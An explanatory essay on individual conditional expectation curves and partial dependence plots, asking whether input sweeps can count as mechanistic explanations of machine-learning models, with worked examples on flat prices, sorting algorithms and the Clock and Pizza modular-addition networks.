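# Varying a Model's Inputs as an Explanation of Its Mechanism, and Where One-Feature Curves Mislead

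## How a model is questioned by changing one input

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and partial dependence plots (PDPs) show how the output of a trained machine-learning model changes when one of its inputs changes. Statisticians devised them for models too complicated to read directly, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks. An analyst can draw one without access to the inside of the model, by running the model on a case, changing one number, running it again and recording the output.

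Medical researchers, engineers and biologists use these graphs, and standard software packages include them. People disagree about what the graphs explain. A curve records only the model's output, but many people who draw one want to know how the model produces that output, or what would happen in the world if the input changed.

### The model as a function

Seen from outside, a trained model is a function that takes a value for each of a fixed list of variables, called input features, and returns an output. A model of flat prices might take floor area and number of rooms and return a price. A learning algorithm builds the function from rows of past data, one per flat, each including the price paid. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the study of a model purely through such pairs of inputs and outputs behavioural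 interpretability. They contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computations.

The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of input values. It includes a flat of 20 m² with nine rooms, and the model returns a price even for that flat. Real data fill only a small fraction of this space, and the fraction shrinks fast as the number of input features grows. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) teaches these methods to clinical researchers using heart-disease data with 1,189 rows and 11 input features. Six of the features are categories, such as sex or type of chest pain, which combine in 288 ways. If the other five, which include age and cholesterol, are each divided into only ten bands, the feature space has 28.8 million cells, and the patients can occupy at most one in about 24,000.

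Many of the empty cells are close to some patient, and the model's output for them may be sensible. Others are far from every patient, so the output is an extrapolation to a combination of inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### From one sweep to an average

An input sweep changes one input feature across its range while the others stay fixed. The analyst takes one row of data, replaces the value of the chosen input feature with each value on a grid in turn, runs the model on every altered copy and joins the outputs with a line. That line is the row's ICE curve. Write *f* for the model, *v* for the value of the swept input feature and *r*ᵢ for the values of all the other input features in row *i*. Then

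ICEᵢ(*v*) = *f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ).

Only *v* changes. Some people call the single curve a ceteris paribus plot, from the Latin for "other things equal" (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves of all *n* rows:

PD(*v*) = [*f*(*v*, *r*₁) + *f*(*v*, *r*₂) + … + *f*(*v*, *r*ₙ)] / *n*.

A PDP plots this average against *v*. In the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Christoph Molnar describes the calculation as forcing every data point to take the value *v* and averaging the predictions, and reports that lay people usually grasp it quickly. The result is an estimate of the average over the whole population from which the rows came.

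The average curve, called partial dependence, came before the individual curves. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy function approximation* as a tool for interpreting boosted trees, which add up a long series of small decision trees. Friedman noted that it would work on any "black box" method, including neural networks. But the average is a useful summary only if the shape of the curve does not depend too strongly on the other inputs. As a check, Friedman suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing those curves with the average.

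That check is more or less the ICE plot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues named it in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2014) and made it the main graph, with a curve for every row. They circulated a preprint in 2013, and the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* published the paper in January 2015.

### Three flats

A model small enough to write down makes the arithmetic visible. Let the price, in thousands of euros, be

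price = 10 × area + 100 × rooms,

and let the data hold three flats: one of 30 m² with 1 room, one of 60 m² with 2 rooms and one of 90 m² with 3. Sweeping the area over 30, 60 and 90 m² gives nine prices.

| | Area set to 30 m² | Area set to 60 m² | Area set to 90 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat with 1 room | **400** | 700 | 1000 |
| Flat with 2 rooms | 500 | **800** | 1100 |
| Flat with 3 rooms | 600 | 900 | **1200** |
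| Average (partial dependence) | 500 | 800 | 1100 |

The first three rows of the table are ICE curves, and the last is their average. Bold type marks the flats that exist. The other six, including a 90 m² flat with a single room, were made up to query the model. They do no harm here, because the formula is the whole model and anyone can read it, but with a trained model such combinations can cause serious errors.

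Partial dependence rises by 300 for every 30 m², or 10 per square metre, which is the number in front of "area" in the formula. A graph of the three real flats rises faster, from 400 to 1200, or about 13.3 per square metre, because the bigger flats also have more rooms. Friedman considered averaging only over rows that have the value *v*, but objected that this would mix the model's dependence on one input with the effects of whatever tends to accompany that input in the data. Partial dependence separates these effects. One drawback is that the average at 30 m² is 500, although the only flat of that size costs 400.

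The three curves are parallel because the model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input feature. An extra room raises every point on the area curve by the same amount. If the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the model contains an interaction, and the curves differ in shape.

Palar and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging with the function sin(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + *x*₁, where both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each ICE curve for *x*₂ holds *x*₁ fixed, which gives an ordinary sine curve moved sideways and up or down by an amount that depends on *x*₁. Averaging these curves partly cancels the sideways shifts and leaves a flatter wave, 0.84 × sin(*x*₂). This is the correct average, but no single value of *x*₁ produces an ICE curve with that shape.

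### Centred and derivative curves

ICE curves often start at different heights, and in a stack of several hundred it is hard to see whether their shapes differ. A centred ICE curve removes the differences in height. It subtracts from each curve that curve's own value at an anchor point *v*\*, for which Goldstein and colleagues recommend the smallest or largest value in the data:

centred ICEᵢ(*v*) = *f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ) − *f*(*v*\*, *r*ᵢ).

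With the anchor at 30 m², all three flats have the same centred curve (0, 300, 600), so the plot shows a single line.

A derivative ICE curve plots the slope of the ICE curve at each value of *v*. For the flats, the slope is 10 everywhere. In any additive model, the derivative curves of all rows coincide. If they differ, the model contains an interaction, which acts at the values of *v* where the curves differ.

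Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on the widely used Boston housing data to predict the median home price in a census tract, then varied the average age of the tract's homes. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, but the centred curves for individual tracts fanned out, some upwards and some downwards, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the full range of prices. The derivative curves were all near zero below an age of roughly 60 and diverged above it. In the chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* from an earlier edition of his book, Molnar calls derivative curves slow to compute and rather impractical.

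### Who uses the curves now

scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library, shows how to draw the ordinary versions of both plots with one command. The general method runs the model on every row of the data for each value on the grid, so testing 50 values on the 1,189 heart patients takes 59,450 predictions.

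Padmanabhan and colleagues offer the two plots to clinical researchers who want to know how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients. Their model is a random forest, and one of its inputs is ST depression, a dip in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate that the heart muscle is short of blood during exercise. The average predicted risk rises gently with the first 2 mm of depression, then steeply, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 mm. But some individual patients' curves are U-shaped, and others run in one direction throughout. A doctor who saw only the PDP could easily assume that every patient's predicted risk follows the same curve. Padmanabhan and colleagues wanted to teach the methods, so they held back no test data, and the curves describe this particular forest rather than heart disease itself.

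In engineering, the model under study is often a surrogate, a faster model trained to imitate a detailed simulation. A simulation of airflow, for example, can be too slow to run thousands of times, so engineers run it on a limited number of designs and train the surrogate on the results. They then vary each of the surrogate's inputs over a range and graph its responses. Palar and colleagues describe such graphs as a way to inspect whether the responses are physically realistic, whether they rise or fall steadily, and where thresholds lie. An engineer who distrusts a point on a curve can run the original simulation at that setting and compare the results, a check that a doctor doesn't have.

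*Inferring Factor Importance with Explainable AI Model for Macrophage Immune Cell Polarization* (November 2026) examines a model that predicts the concentration of STAT1, a signalling protein, under simulated conditions. The researchers first ranked the input features with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. A ranking does not show how the prediction changes over an input's range, so they added ICE curves and PDPs for some of the high-ranking regulators. The ICE curves varied greatly between simulated conditions, and several jumped abruptly around the middle of the range. The researchers interpret this variation as evidence that the regulators' effects depend on the surrounding regulatory state. They may well be right, but the curves describe the model's behaviour and cannot by themselves show that the system it models behaves the same way.

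### "Probing" and "feature"

The word "probing" is used differently in this area than in research on neural networks. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that methods such as ICE "probe the black-box", meaning that they query a model from outside. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines a probing classifier as one that learns to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For example, a researcher might feed sentences to a language model, record the activity at one layer, and train a small second model to tell from that activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the second model succeeds, the information is present at that layer. This method requires access to the model's internal activity and doesn't involve an input sweep.

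The word "feature" is even more ambiguous. To a statistician, a feature is a column in a table, such as age or floor area. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in a network's activation space (the space of possible patterns of activity in one part of the network) that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it, but they also call pixels "input features" in the same survey. Even people who agree that features are internal use the word for several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits.

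Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that an internal pattern can also be confused with the thing it stands for. In a network that recognises photographs, a pixel is an input feature, and a pattern of activity that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge is an internal feature. The bridge in the picture is a property of the image spread over thousands of pixels, so it is neither kind of feature, and sweeping a single pixel will not add or remove it. One-feature curves therefore suit models whose separate inputs mean something on their own, as the columns of a table usually do.

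### Explanation and error

Goldstein and colleagues present their ICE plots as insight into how a learning algorithm uses its inputs to make predictions. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) disagrees, arguing that an ICE plot "does not expose the model's structure" because the same procedure produces a family of curves for any model and does not indicate whether the function is additive or multiplicative. This goes too far on additivity, because if the ICE curves for one input feature are not parallel, the model is not additive.

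Even when we know a function's structure, a machine could compute it in different ways. A program that looks up the nine flat prices in a table would give the same three curves as one that multiplies and adds. So it is an open question whether changing inputs and recording outputs can explain a model's mechanism (roughly, its parts and how they work together to produce the output) or only describes the behaviour that a mechanism would have to account for.

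One-feature curves can also mislead people who only want to know what the model does, not how it works inside. In the flats example, two thirds of the queries described flats that do not exist, and in the sine example the average curve had a shape that matched no individual case. Both examples were harmless because the formula was available to check against. A trained model usually has no readable formula, so the analyst needs to know which combinations of input features make a curve misleading and whether another kind of curve would do better.

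## What makes an explanation of a model mechanistic

A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts of a thing work together to produce what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a metal rod that expands when heated. A non-mechanistic explanation cites the law that metals expand as they get hotter, with a coefficient that gives the amount. The mechanistic explanation is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart on average, which lengthens the rod.

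An ICE curve looks more like the law. A graph of the rod's length against its temperature would be an input sweep of the rod, and an engineer could use it to leave the right gap between rails without knowing anything about atoms. Whether such a curve can ever count as mechanistic depends on the definition, and researchers use several conflicting ones.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of their examples from biology, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across the gap between them, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting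 and binding are activities. Organisation matters too, because the cells must sit close together and the steps must happen in the right order. Other philosophers speak of "parts" and "operations" or "interactions", but Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, reports that most of them agree that mechanisms have these two kinds of component.

Machamer and colleagues also want an explanation without gaps. If a diagram of a mechanism reads A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a known activity, and an arrow that doesn't is a gap.

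An input sweep gives the starting condition (the input values) and the finishing condition (the output). It also gives the regularity, because a trained model normally returns the same output for the same inputs. But it doesn't show what happens in between. For the three flats, the whole explanation would be an arrow from area to price, with no activity connecting them. Machamer and colleagues accept that generalisations about inputs and outputs are useful for describing mechanisms, but they call a description in only those terms "artificial and impoverished". They don't claim that every explanation in science describes a mechanism, so a curve could fail their test and still explain something.

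Williams and colleagues mention a related contrast, drawn by the philosophers Kaplan and Craver in 2011, between mechanistic models, which capture the causal structure of a system, and merely descriptive or "phenomenal" models, which aren't meant to. An equation fitted to measurements of the rod would be phenomenal. An ICE curve is harder to classify. It shows no structure inside the model, but it is more than a record of which values go together, because the analyst sets the input instead of waiting for it to vary.

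Whether an explanation is mechanistic also depends on what we want to explain. Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms are nested, so a part of one mechanism has its own mechanism at the level below. Suppose a bank's software scores each loan application with a trained model, compares the score with a cut-off and sends a letter. The model is one part of that mechanism, and an ICE curve describes how its score for an applicant changes with income. The curve therefore belongs in a mechanistic explanation of why the bank refused a loan, but it does not help explain how, one level down, the model arrives at the score.

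### Definitions written for neural networks

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for mechanistic analysis. It must examine the model's internals, such as neurons, internal features or learned parameters. It must also make causal claims and support them with interventions, not correlations alone. Their examples of intervention all act inside the network. Ablation switches a component off, patching replaces its activity with activity from another run, and steering shifts the activity in a chosen direction.

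A sweep is an intervention, so it meets the causal condition, at least for claims about an input's effect on an output. It doesn't meet the condition about internals, because the analyst never looks at anything between the input and the output. A plain probing classifier reads internal activity, but it supports no causal claim until researchers alter that activity and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues place input attribution methods, which score inputs by their influence, outside mechanistic interpretability. These methods identify the inputs that matter, but not the computations that link them to the output.

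The label "mechanistic" was originally meant to exclude methods like varying a model's inputs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the label to the researcher Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of connected components inside a network, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. A simple saliency map measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. That rate is the slope of the pixel's ICE curve at its actual value, so saliency maps and sweeps are closely related.

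Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four senses in which people now use "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms at the level of the network's intermediate representations. Their example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) locate an earlier "A" and work with heads that attend to whatever followed it. They explicitly exclude tests that use only input-output pairs from this sense.

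Some researchers want an even narrower definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet that standard because they are only part of the path. A complete explanation would also have to show how the network recognises the repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to earlier occurrences of "B" to predicting "B". A sweep doesn't meet the standard either, because it records inputs and outputs but none of the steps between them.

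The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not, and a sweep doesn't qualify under that sense either. The other two senses are cultural. In the narrow one, "mechanistic" means work from a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about AI safety and at first published mostly on blogs and forums. In the broad one, it means all interpretability research. An ICE plot could therefore count as mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense because of who drew it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a popular guide by Neel Nanda that classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

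Saphra and Wiegreffe take a causal mechanism to be a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects, in a lawlike way. A trained model is such a function, and a sweep traces a slice of it. The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" therefore excludes sweeps only because of its extra clause about intermediate representations, and that clause needs a justification.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Their classification includes approaches that alter "the network or its inputs". This probably refers to experiments such as changing a word in a sentence to see which internal components respond, although the wording could also cover input sweeps. A sweep that records only the output doesn't meet their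 definition, because it gives the analyst no inner computations to translate.

### Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most detailed definition. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A sweep meets some of these criteria better than others.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it. A chatbot, for example, contains both a language model and a procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. A sweep meets this criterion if the analyst runs it on the model alone, but not if they run it on the bank's whole lending software.

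An explanation is *ontic* if it refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation has the right step-by-step form, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. An ICE curve is arguably ontic, because the model takes in the areas on the horizontal axis and returns the prices on the vertical axis. It is less clear that a partial dependence curve is, because its shape may not match any of the model's ICE curves, as in the sine example.

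An explanation is *causal-mechanistic* if it follows an unbroken chain of causes from the beginning to the phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that cite a correlation, a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law. A sweep is better than a correlation because the analyst changes the input and nothing else. But it has only one step, from input to output, so it isn't causal-mechanistic. Naming a real component isn't enough either. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but doesn't explain how they make the cube heavy.

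An explanation is *falsifiable* if it yields predictions that a test could prove wrong, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains. Sweeps do well on this criterion. The recorded points only show what the model output for those inputs, but reading the curve between them, or applying it to another row, gives a prediction that one more run of the model can check.

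A sweep of the bare model thus clearly meets two of the conditions and arguably meets a third. It fails the condition about the chain of causes, for the same reason it failed the test of Machamer and colleagues.

### The case for calling a sweep an explanation

The philosopher James Woodward gives a different account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. The difference has to come from an intervention, which is a change to the supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. Such a change takes one line of code in a trained model, but it is very hard to arrange in a housing market, because nobody can enlarge a flat and be sure that nothing else about it changes.

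The model returns 800 for the flat of 60 m² with two rooms. If the area were changed to 90 m² and the number of rooms stayed the same, it would return 1100. A table of the real flats would not show the effect of this intervention, because it contains no 90 m² flat with two rooms. The real 90 m² flat costs 1200, but it has three rooms. The statement about the intervention is still true, because it describes the model rather than the market.

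So on Woodward's account, the sweep explains the model's output. Critics of one-feature curves can't easily dismiss this account, because some of them rely on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Woodward's book for their causal-mechanistic condition, but they take the requirement that the explanation cover the whole process from the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Peter Lipton. Williams and colleagues cite Woodward for the point that mechanistic explanations support intervention, because they identify the components that someone could change. A sweep also supports intervention, but only on the inputs.

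A causal explanation of an output by an input isn't necessarily mechanistic. A visitor who knows that pressing a doorbell's button makes it ring can explain the ringing and control it, without knowing whether a wire or a radio signal connects the button to the bell. The visitor's explanation lacks this intermediate step, which Machamer and colleagues label B.

A defender of input sweeps can reply that every mechanistic explanation leaves some parts unexplained. Explaining the prediction of "B" by attention heads that locate an earlier "A" describes what the heads do, but not how the arithmetic inside each head does it. A researcher who switches a head off and watches the output also treats that head as a black box. A circuit diagram is then a set of small, connected input-output relations. If those are acceptable, it seems arbitrary to reject a single large relation between the whole model's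 inputs and its output.

But joining them makes a difference by Woodward's own standard. When an explanation includes an intermediate stage, we can also use it to answer questions about changes to that stage, including damage and repair. Cutting the doorbell's wire, for example, would stop the ringing even though the button still works. This wider range of interventions is a good reason for the clause about intermediate representations. It makes the difference between a sweep and a circuit partly one of degree, but it is sensible to draw the line at explanations with no intermediate stage. A sweep gives a causal explanation that isn't yet mechanistic, unless the curve happens to describe a part of the model.

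### An additive model

In an additive model, it can. Such a model has the form

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ) = *c* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *c* is a constant and each *g* is the term for one input feature. The centred ICE curve for the first input feature is

*f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ) − *f*(*v*\*, *r*ᵢ) = *g*₁(*v*) − *g*₁(*v*\*).

The constant and all the other terms cancel, leaving *g*₁ shifted up or down by a fixed amount. If the program actually evaluates the terms one at a time and adds them up, the curve fully describes what one part of the computation does.

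The two curves, both swept from a single flat, are also enough to predict the price of every flat in the feature space. A flat of 30 m² with one room costs 400. The area curve adds 10 × (area − 30) to that price, and the room curve adds 100 × (rooms − 1). For 90 m² and three rooms, this gives 400 + 600 + 200 = 1200, which is the correct price.

The example shows that learning about a model's internals and looking inside the model are separate things, though the definitions treat them as one. The slope of the area curve, 10, is a learned parameter, which Barez and colleagues list among a model's internals, and the analyst found it without looking inside. By their definition this still isn't mechanistic analysis, because they define a way of investigating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define what an explanation must contain, so they have less reason to object to calling the result mechanistic.

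The analyst needs to know that the program works term by term, and the curves don't establish this. A program that computes 10 × (area + 10 × rooms) gives every flat the same price as one that computes 10 × area + 100 × rooms, but it never computes 100 × rooms. For a simple linear formula, the question rarely comes up in practice, since anyone who has the formula can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list linear models among the models that are interpretable by design.

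### A lookup table

Another program might look up the nine flat prices in a table. Varying the area with the number of rooms fixed at one, then two, then three recovers every entry. The full set of ICE curves is therefore a copy of the table, which is nearly the whole mechanism. The curves omit only how the program searches for the matching entry.

Even so, the curves could be misleading about the mechanism. They are parallel, which suggests a program that adds a term for area to a term for rooms, but this program does no addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The formula 10 × area + 100 × rooms is behaviourally faithful to the table but not explanatorily faithful.

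Copying out a table also seems a poor explanation, even if the copy is complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, a good explanation uses regularities to reproduce many observations from a short statement. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file doesn't make its contents easier to understand. The formula reduces nine prices to two coefficients. If the prices followed no pattern, no summary would be shorter than the list, and by this standard there would be nothing to understand.

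Listing every input with its output quickly becomes impractical. The heart-disease data had 28.8 million possible input combinations when each numerical input was cut into ten bands. Sweeping one numerical input over its ten bands for each of the 1,189 patients covers at most 11,890 combinations, or about 0.04 per cent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any explanation based on inputs and outputs must therefore either leave out large areas of the input space or lump many cases together. An ICE plot leaves cases out, and a PDP also lumps together the ones it includes.

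### A deep network

In a deep network, where the computation passes through many layers, a curve usually corresponds to no part at all. A network with only two internal units already shows the problem. Unit A outputs area − 50 when the area is above 50 m², and zero otherwise. Unit B outputs 50 − area when the area is below 50 m², and zero otherwise. The network returns the price

500 + 10 × A − 10 × B.

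A sweep from 30 to 90 m² gives a straight line from 300 to 900, with a slope of 10. Inside the network, B raises the price below 50 m² and A raises it above, but the line has no kink at 50 m². Switching A off would hold the price at 500 for every flat larger than 50 m². Nobody could predict this from the ICE curve of the intact network.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass information through a running total called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write its value after layer *L* as

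*h*_L = *h*₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where *h*₀ represents the input, each Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads and each MLP is the output of a block that transforms the information at one position in the text. This looks like an additive model, but the terms belong to components of the network and not to input features. Each component reads the total that earlier components have left, so its term can depend on many of the inputs at once. If an analyst changes one word, many terms change together, and a record of the output shows only their net effect.

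Looking at single neurons doesn't solve this either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The meaningful parts may be patterns spread over many neurons.

Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a good explanation. Every neural network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation, a complete trace of its computation on a given input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network returns a particular output for that input, but it is so long and low-level that a reader would typically learn very little from it.

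### The word and the substance

The table gives the verdict on ordinary input sweeps under each definition.

| Definition | Additive model | Lookup table | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machamer and colleagues: parts, activities, organisation | Yes, if the analyst knows that the program adds separate terms | Yes, if the analyst knows how the program retrieves entries | No |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: four conditions | Yes, on the same proviso | Yes, on the same proviso | No |
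| Barez and colleagues: internals and causal claims | No | No | No |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka: inner computations as algorithms | No | No | No |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: both technical senses | No | No | No |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: narrow cultural sense | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: broad cultural sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

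In the two cases that have a proviso, the curves show what each part contains, but the analyst needs another source to learn how the parts fit together.

Much of the disagreement in the table is about the word "mechanistic". Two people may agree on every fact about a model, even if one calls an ICE plot mechanistic because it belongs to interpretability research and the other refuses because it ignores the internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they attach no value judgement to the term and that other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that behavioural evidence can help find mechanisms, which is consistent with all of these definitions.

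Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "mechanistic". One is whether a particular model computes a separate term for each input feature, which an engineer can check by inspecting its internals. Another is whether people who know a model's internal organisation can predict its behaviour better than people who don't. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such knowledge lets researchers anticipate how a system will respond to novel inputs, and that separate methods tailored to specific contexts usually can't. This can't be true of every model, since in the additive model two curves were enough to predict the price of every possible flat. It is much more plausible for deep networks, where a curve drawn from one row of data may not hold for the next.

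## Whether outputs can reveal how a model computes

A curve that matches no part of a network could still be evidence about the parts, just as a doctor can infer a fault in the heart from electrodes on the skin. The main argument against sweeps is that outputs cannot serve as evidence in this way:

1. Systems with different mechanisms can give the same outputs.
2. A behavioural method records only outputs.
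3. Therefore a behavioural method cannot tell those mechanisms apart.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who some forty years ago called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. For Pylyshyn, strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm running on the same basic operations.

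The conclusion follows only if "the same outputs" means every output the method could record. Many pairs of systems that people describe as behaving alike don't meet that standard.

### Degrees of agreement

Two models can agree on all the test data and differ almost everywhere else. The formula 13⅓ × area gives the three real flats the same prices as 10 × area + 100 × rooms, so accuracy on those flats can't distinguish the two formulas. A sweep can, because for a flat of 90 m² with one room, the area-only formula returns 1200 and the other returns 1000. Sweeps are better than test data at distinguishing such models because they include combinations of inputs that the data don't contain.

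Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define the degrees in between. Two models *f* and *g* are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε

for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs in the set. The two price formulas are (0, 0)-functionally equivalent on the three flats but not on the feature space. Only if both ε and δ are zero on the whole feature space is there no query that could separate two models.

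A model's answer can also leave out part of its output. A classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer and reports the answer with the highest score. Two classifiers can therefore choose the same answer for every input while giving different scores.

Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But its predictions stop matching people's choices when experimenters reword a task slightly in a way that changes its meaning for people. Centaur also often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. These tests are all behavioural, and their results are evidence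 that Centaur arrives at its answers differently from people.

### Sorting

Two programs can be functionally equivalent, returning the same output for every input, even though they compute it differently. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they return the same result for every other list of numbers. An analyst who changed one number at a time and recorded the sorted lists would get identical records from both programs.

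The second premise needs a qualification about timing. Insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons to sort a thousand numbers in random order, and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000, so you could tell them apart by timing them. Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude timing from the outputs they consider. Timing would help less with a plain neural network, because such a network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input.

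Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built a similar contrast into transformers. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six methods, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. They hard-coded each method as a transformer, then generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. All 600 models scored at least 96 per cent, so any two disagreed on at most 8 per cent of the test lists.

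Sun and Toneva then compared the models' internal representations, using a score that is close to 1 when the representations can't be used to tell two groups of models apart. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The representations therefore distinguished models that accuracy did not. Outputs might still distinguish them too, since the models are not exactly equivalent and their errors might follow different patterns.

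### Clock and Pizza

The best-known example from trained networks is addition on a circle, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that networks with slightly different designs learn different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing each number at a point on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points to get the answer, as a person does with the hour hand. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice the midpoint is in. Adding angles requires multiplication, which the attention mechanism can perform. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute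 values, which a network's simpler units can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard transformer and the Pizza in one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value.

If *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, *c* is a candidate answer and *w* is the angle for one step round the circle, the two algorithms give *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

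The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour face, where *w* is 30°, both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 make 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6. The factor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest unless it is zero. That happens when the numbers are exactly opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies in no slice. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network compensates by using several circles with different step sizes. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

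With all their circles, both networks get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums right, but their scores differ, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to classify them. Their measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart with how much it varies over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. An analyst who could see the scores could calculate it by querying each network on all 3,481 pairs, without examining its internals. Clock and Pizza therefore support the first premise only if we consider their answers and ignore their scores.

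Inferring an algorithm from scores is risky, though. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studies networks that add modulo 31 and tests the Clock and Pizza formulas on artificial scores. The Clock formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in scores made with the Pizza formula, and the Pizza formula did equally well on Clock scores. An analyst who considered only one formula could easily have taken 81 per cent as confirmation. Distance irrelevance was more decisive. Its values for the trained networks, between 0.976 and 0.990, clearly indicate the Clock algorithm rather than Pizza.

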